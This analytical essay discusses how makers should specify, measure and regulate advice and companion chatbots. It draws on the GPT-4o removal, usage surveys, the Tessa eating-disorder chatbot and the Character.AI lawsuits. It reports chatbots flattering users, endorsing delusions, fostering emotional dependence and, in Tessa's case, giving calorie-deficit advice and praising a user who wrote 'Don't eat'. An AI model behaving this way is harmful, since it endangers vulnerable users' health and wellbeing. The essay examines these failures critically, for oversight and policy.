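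The right to choose a companion doesn't oblige a company to supply it forever. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* argues that OpenAI did not owe people continued access to GPT-4o, but did owe them protection from unhealthy attachment. That seems right about access, but people who had built a business or a daily routine around the model had a reasonable claim to notice and help in moving to another, and in August 2025 they got neither. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change as forced or imposed also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts described the change that way, so this is only weak evidence that the manner of the removal mattered.

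OpenAI said it made the final removal to concentrate on the models most people use, which is a commercial reason, not a paternalistic one. Wu recounts a clearer case of paternalism from September 2025, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Switching models when someone is planning suicide resembles pulling the man back from the bridge, but it is difficult to justify when the user is merely sad and has chosen GPT-4o for its manner.

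### Four possible goals

| Goal | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | The user liked the reply on reading it | Flattery raises ratings, and people affected by the advice have no vote |
| Time spent or return visits | People keep finding a reason to use the chatbot | Dependence raises the figure, and quick, effective help lowers it |
| Later endorsement | The user still approves after seeing the results | The chatbot may have changed the user's standards, and dissatisfied people may have left |
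| Measured wellbeing | Mood, loneliness or social ties have improved | Effects may be too small or slow to detect, and questionnaires omit much of what people want |

Time spent is probably the worst of these goals for a chatbot that gives advice. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research finding that conversations tended to go on longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The delusions themselves may partly explain the length, but a company that rewarded long conversations would favour such replies either way. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* sensibly treats harms as hypotheses to check when people infer them only from commercial incentives, since a company may earn money from engagement without training its chatbot to prolong it.

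Measuring later endorsement gives users time to discover what the advice did. In the quarrel chatbot example, the second survey showed which version was better because everyone answered it. If everyone who had not made up had stopped using the chatbot, and the company had surveyed only the remaining users, both versions would have averaged 8. Some users also have a motive to defend bad advice. A woman who broke with her brother because a chatbot encouraged her to may find it painful to admit that she shouldn't have.

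Measured wellbeing depends less on what users think of the product, but it is easy to misuse as a target. A company could raise its users' average score by discouraging unhappy people from signing up. Many people also use chatbots for things that don't make them happier. A student who gets help with a difficult thesis may be more anxious for a year and still be right to want that help. A chatbot that steered her towards an easier subject to improve her score would be paternalistic.

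Because these measures fail in different ways, makers can learn a lot when the results conflict. High ratings followed by regret suggest flattery, and long sessions that achieve little suggest that the chatbot is wasting people's time. The company with the quarrel chatbot could start from the frank version, which mended more quarrels, and use first-session ratings to improve its tone. If gentler wording raised the rating from 6.8 to 7.5 and people still apologised as often, the ratings would have helped the company make its advice kinder without making it less effective.

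## Whether a stated purpose holds once people use the chatbot

Even with a good measure of success, a company still has to find out whether people use its chatbot for its intended purpose. People who want makers to settle a purpose before building assume that it will limit what the chatbot becomes, while those who prefer to correct a chatbot after release expect users to find other uses for it. Both sides have evidence. People now use general-purpose assistants for things far removed from office tasks, and one chatbot with a narrow, well-tested purpose stopped keeping to it after a software upgrade.

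### What people use general-purpose assistants for

Most people who turn to AI for company don't use a product made for it. Before their trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 British participants how they had used AI in the previous year. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT for this, and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. The sample matched the census, but people who volunteer to talk to a chatbot for a month may be keener on AI than the general population, so 33% could be too high.

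American surveys give similar figures. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. The results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the surveys of American teenagers that the same paper cites, 13% use AI for emotional support and 52% regularly use it for companionship.

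Researchers who count conversations instead of people get much smaller numbers. The largest recent study is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which published its first reports in October 2026. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. When a language model labeled each conversation by its main subject, health was the most common, at 10.2%. When a classifier checked every conversation for health, including emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations. Anthropic's estimate for Claude, which covers emotional support, advice and companionship, is 2.9%.

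A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. Suppose 100 people each have 200 conversations with an assistant in a year. If 25 of them seek comfort about twice a month, those conversations make up about 600 of the 20,000, or 3%.

The Rutgers figure may differ from the British one for other reasons too. It covers only ChatGPT, and only people who agreed to share their conversations with researchers, which someone with a painful secret might refuse to do. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 13% of American adults said they had told a chatbot something they had told no human. The British survey also counted "social interaction", which a classifier for emotional support could miss.

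People ask chatbots for advice more often than for comfort. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought guidance on what to do next in their lives in about 6% of a million Claude conversations. The share may be about 15% for ChatGPT, with nearly half of it concerning relationships and other interpersonal problems. The ChatGPT figures come from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*, as described in Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026). The two companies may have defined "advice" differently, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between their products.

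### How a tool becomes a confidant

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people mostly start confiding in AI by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a sympathetic reply. The assistant is available at any hour, and confiding in it carries no risk of embarrassment. After a good experience, people think better of AI as a confidant and are more likely to confide in it again.

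Their most direct evidence comes from the month-long ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. People assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed.

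The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations shift people's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence that people have such conversations without meaning to, because the researchers told one group to have them. The group that chose its own topics is closer to ordinary use. Participants also reported their own preferences, which may not match whom they later confided in.

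The mix of uses also changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion less often than as an assistant, but that companion use rose gradually over the period studied. A maker who based a specification on measurements of use at launch would have had to keep measuring.

### Tessa

Tessa began with a much narrower purpose than ChatGPT. Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities designed it to deliver Body Positive, a course of eight conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Tessa ran on software from X2AI, later known as Cass. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues explain in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022) that they wrote Tessa's replies in advance so that they could control them.

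Scripted replies also carried risks. When Tessa asked one woman what made her feel good about herself, the woman answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to "keep on recognizing your great qualities". Another user, asked for a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated her on her hard work. The team found these exchanges by reading transcripts every month, and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. Reading more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users took at most 60 hours over six months. The team found only minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of comments, but still advised regular review of a "finalized" program because a later change could introduce new faults.

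The course had modest benefits. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen more among Tessa's users, by 0.19 standard deviations, and their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. Their wider symptoms of eating disorders had improved more than the other group's at three months, but not at six. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far women had absorbed the ideal of thinness. Comparison with a waiting list makes any treatment look better, but few chatbots have as much evidence to support them.

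In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which let Tessa compose replies that nobody had written in advance. The following spring the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had funded Tessa, decided to close its telephone helpline. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that NEDA would move towards automated help, including Tessa.

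Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot Tessa in May 2023. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her how many pounds she could lose each week and gave her a daily calorie limit and a calorie deficit to aim for. The advice sounded to her like what Weight Watchers had told her when she was ten. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

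The parties disagree about how this happened. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about the change and NEDA would not have approved it. Cheddar's *how chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* quotes a NEDA statement that its arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, said the version they tested could use only prewritten replies. According to Thompson in VentureBeat's *eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, Cass also reported unusual activity that suggested an attack by malicious users or bots. An attack would not explain Maxwell's result, because she asked ordinary questions.

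### What failed in Tessa's case

Tessa's purpose was sound, and it made the fault easy to recognise. A fitness chatbot could give a healthy adult the same figures without much controversy, but they were plainly wrong coming from a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, and nobody at NEDA or Cass defended them.

But NEDA had also extended Tessa's purpose. For the trial, the researchers had excluded women who already had an eating disorder and given them NEDA's helpline details. When NEDA promoted Tessa while closing that helpline, people with eating disorders were likely to try a chatbot that nobody had tested on them. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate, and that NEDA had not meant to offer Tessa as a substitute for human contact. That may be true, but callers who found the line closed could not have known this.

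The design failed in that the upgrade removed the one feature that made Tessa predictable. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes how predictable it had ever been, since the original version already used an algorithm to judge the mood of users' messages and sometimes replied badly. This objection has some merit. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws says this advice came from the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Ostroff thinks the harm is the same whichever kind of program produced the words. However, a team can read a script before release and delete a bad line, which it can't do with replies the program has yet to compose.

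The most serious failure seems to have been in oversight. Cass could change how Tessa produced its replies, NEDA was publicly responsible for it, and the psychologists who knew what it must never say no longer controlled it. Thompson said that nobody had seen anything like Maxwell's conversation among 5,289 users, yet NEDA had forwarded Ostroff's complaint seven months earlier, and Rauws says NEDA reported another bad answer, this time from the generative feature, in early 2023. Cass fixed each bad reply after learning of it. The regular transcript reviews that the designers had recommended would have been a better way to find out whether these were isolated mistakes.

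It would also have taken little work. If 1% of conversations contained dieting advice, a reviewer who read 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers also have to decide how much weight to give a maker's account of what a product is for. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers of both kinds of use and keep monitoring the system after they sell it.

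These definitions suit a chatbot like Tessa. If a European company sold a chatbot to treat eating disorders, the chatbot would probably be a medical device, and the AI Act as adopted would class it as high-risk if device law required an outside body to certify it. The company would have to plan for the likelihood that an underweight user would ask how to lose weight. Replacing scripted replies with generated ones would probably count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment, unless the original assessment had allowed for the change, so Cass and NEDA might have had their argument before the upgrade rather than after it.

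The same definitions fit general-purpose assistants badly. If a company says its assistant is for almost anything, comforting a lonely man is part of that purpose, so it can't be misuse. If the company says the assistant is for work and study, comforting him is misuse foreseeable from the surveys, but the duty to assess such misuse applies only to high-risk systems. A therapy chatbot can therefore face stricter rules than an assistant that far more people use for the same thing, because the chatbot's maker was candid about its purpose.

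The Act partly fills this gap by regulating general-purpose models separately. Their developers must document the tasks they intend a model to perform. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include foreseeable harm to public health. A business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The words "or the effect" mean a company cannot defend itself simply by showing it never intended the distortion.

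The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Its duties on high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives much less weight to a maker's stated purpose because it defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The exemption for customer service and technical help covers only bots that people use for nothing else. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to rely on this exemption when so many users confide in the assistant, though courts have yet to settle the point.

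An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

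Shi and colleagues want the law to clearly cover general-purpose assistants. They cite Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which no one had marketed to him as a companion. His family told the US Senate that the chatbot had presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did.

They also object that the law deals with single conversations, while the harm they fear builds up over months. They would require assistants to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, limit what assistants remember of emotional conversations, and make large companies publish independent audits of whether heavy users withdraw from other people. The audits are the most useful proposal, because no one can see such a change in a single chat. The case for limiting memory is weaker, since memory made little difference to how people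 saw the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Telling users that the conversation has shifted might feel like a rebuff to someone who has just admitted to being unhappy.

### Defective design and harmful content: the Character.AI litigation

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. Character.AI presented the characters as fiction and displayed a reminder that what they said was made up. Garcia argued that the company had still built a dangerous product and given it to children.

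American law makes it hard to hold a company liable for words. The First Amendment protects speech, and product liability covers defective goods, such as a car with bad brakes, but generally not the ideas in a book. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Garcia's lawyers pointed to choices in the app's design, including the lack of a proper age check or a way for users to report or exclude indecent material, and characters designed to seem like real people.

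In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death.

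In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar cases in other states. They did not disclose the terms. Conway's ruling may influence other judges but does not bind them. In November 2025, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

The distinction between design and content works well for an age check, which a court can examine without reading any conversations. It is harder to apply to a character that tells a boy it loves him. Those words are content, but the model produced them because of how the company trained and instructed it. Treating every such sentence as "expression" would put the most important design choices beyond the reach of product law, while treating them all as "design" could make a company liable for a sad story. The steering experiment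 suggests a middle course, since Kirk and colleagues made a model more or less relationship-seeking across whole conversations. A plaintiff might show that a company chose a general tendency of this kind, without asking the court to punish any particular sentence.

### What a written purpose can do

A specification is useful even if users ignore it, because the makers can test the chatbot against it. NEDA could have used Tessa's purpose to write, in an afternoon, twenty differently worded requests for help with losing weight, and tried them on the chatbot after every change to the software. Without a purpose, a tester would not know whether a calorie target was a good answer.

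A specification can also assign responsibility if it names people and what they control. The purpose "prevent eating disorders" left unclear whether Cass could add a generative feature. A clause requiring the psychologists' written consent to any change in how Tessa produced its replies would have settled that and left little room for two incompatible accounts of the contract. A specification can also justify limits to users. People are more likely to accept a refusal to discuss diets if the chatbot can tell them what it is for and where else to go.

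A chatbot's users may change after its purpose is written down, or a supplier may change the software, so someone has to monitor the chatbot in use. The method depends on the product. NEDA could have reviewed a few hundred of Tessa's conversations each month. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would have to classify millions of conversations automatically, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and follow a group of consenting users for long enough to see whether they stop ringing their friends. The results should go to somebody with the authority to change the product or withdraw it. They may also show that the stated purpose is out of date. If a company describes its assistant as a tool for work but finds that a quarter of its users go to it for comfort, it has to design and test the assistant for that use or take real steps to discourage that use.
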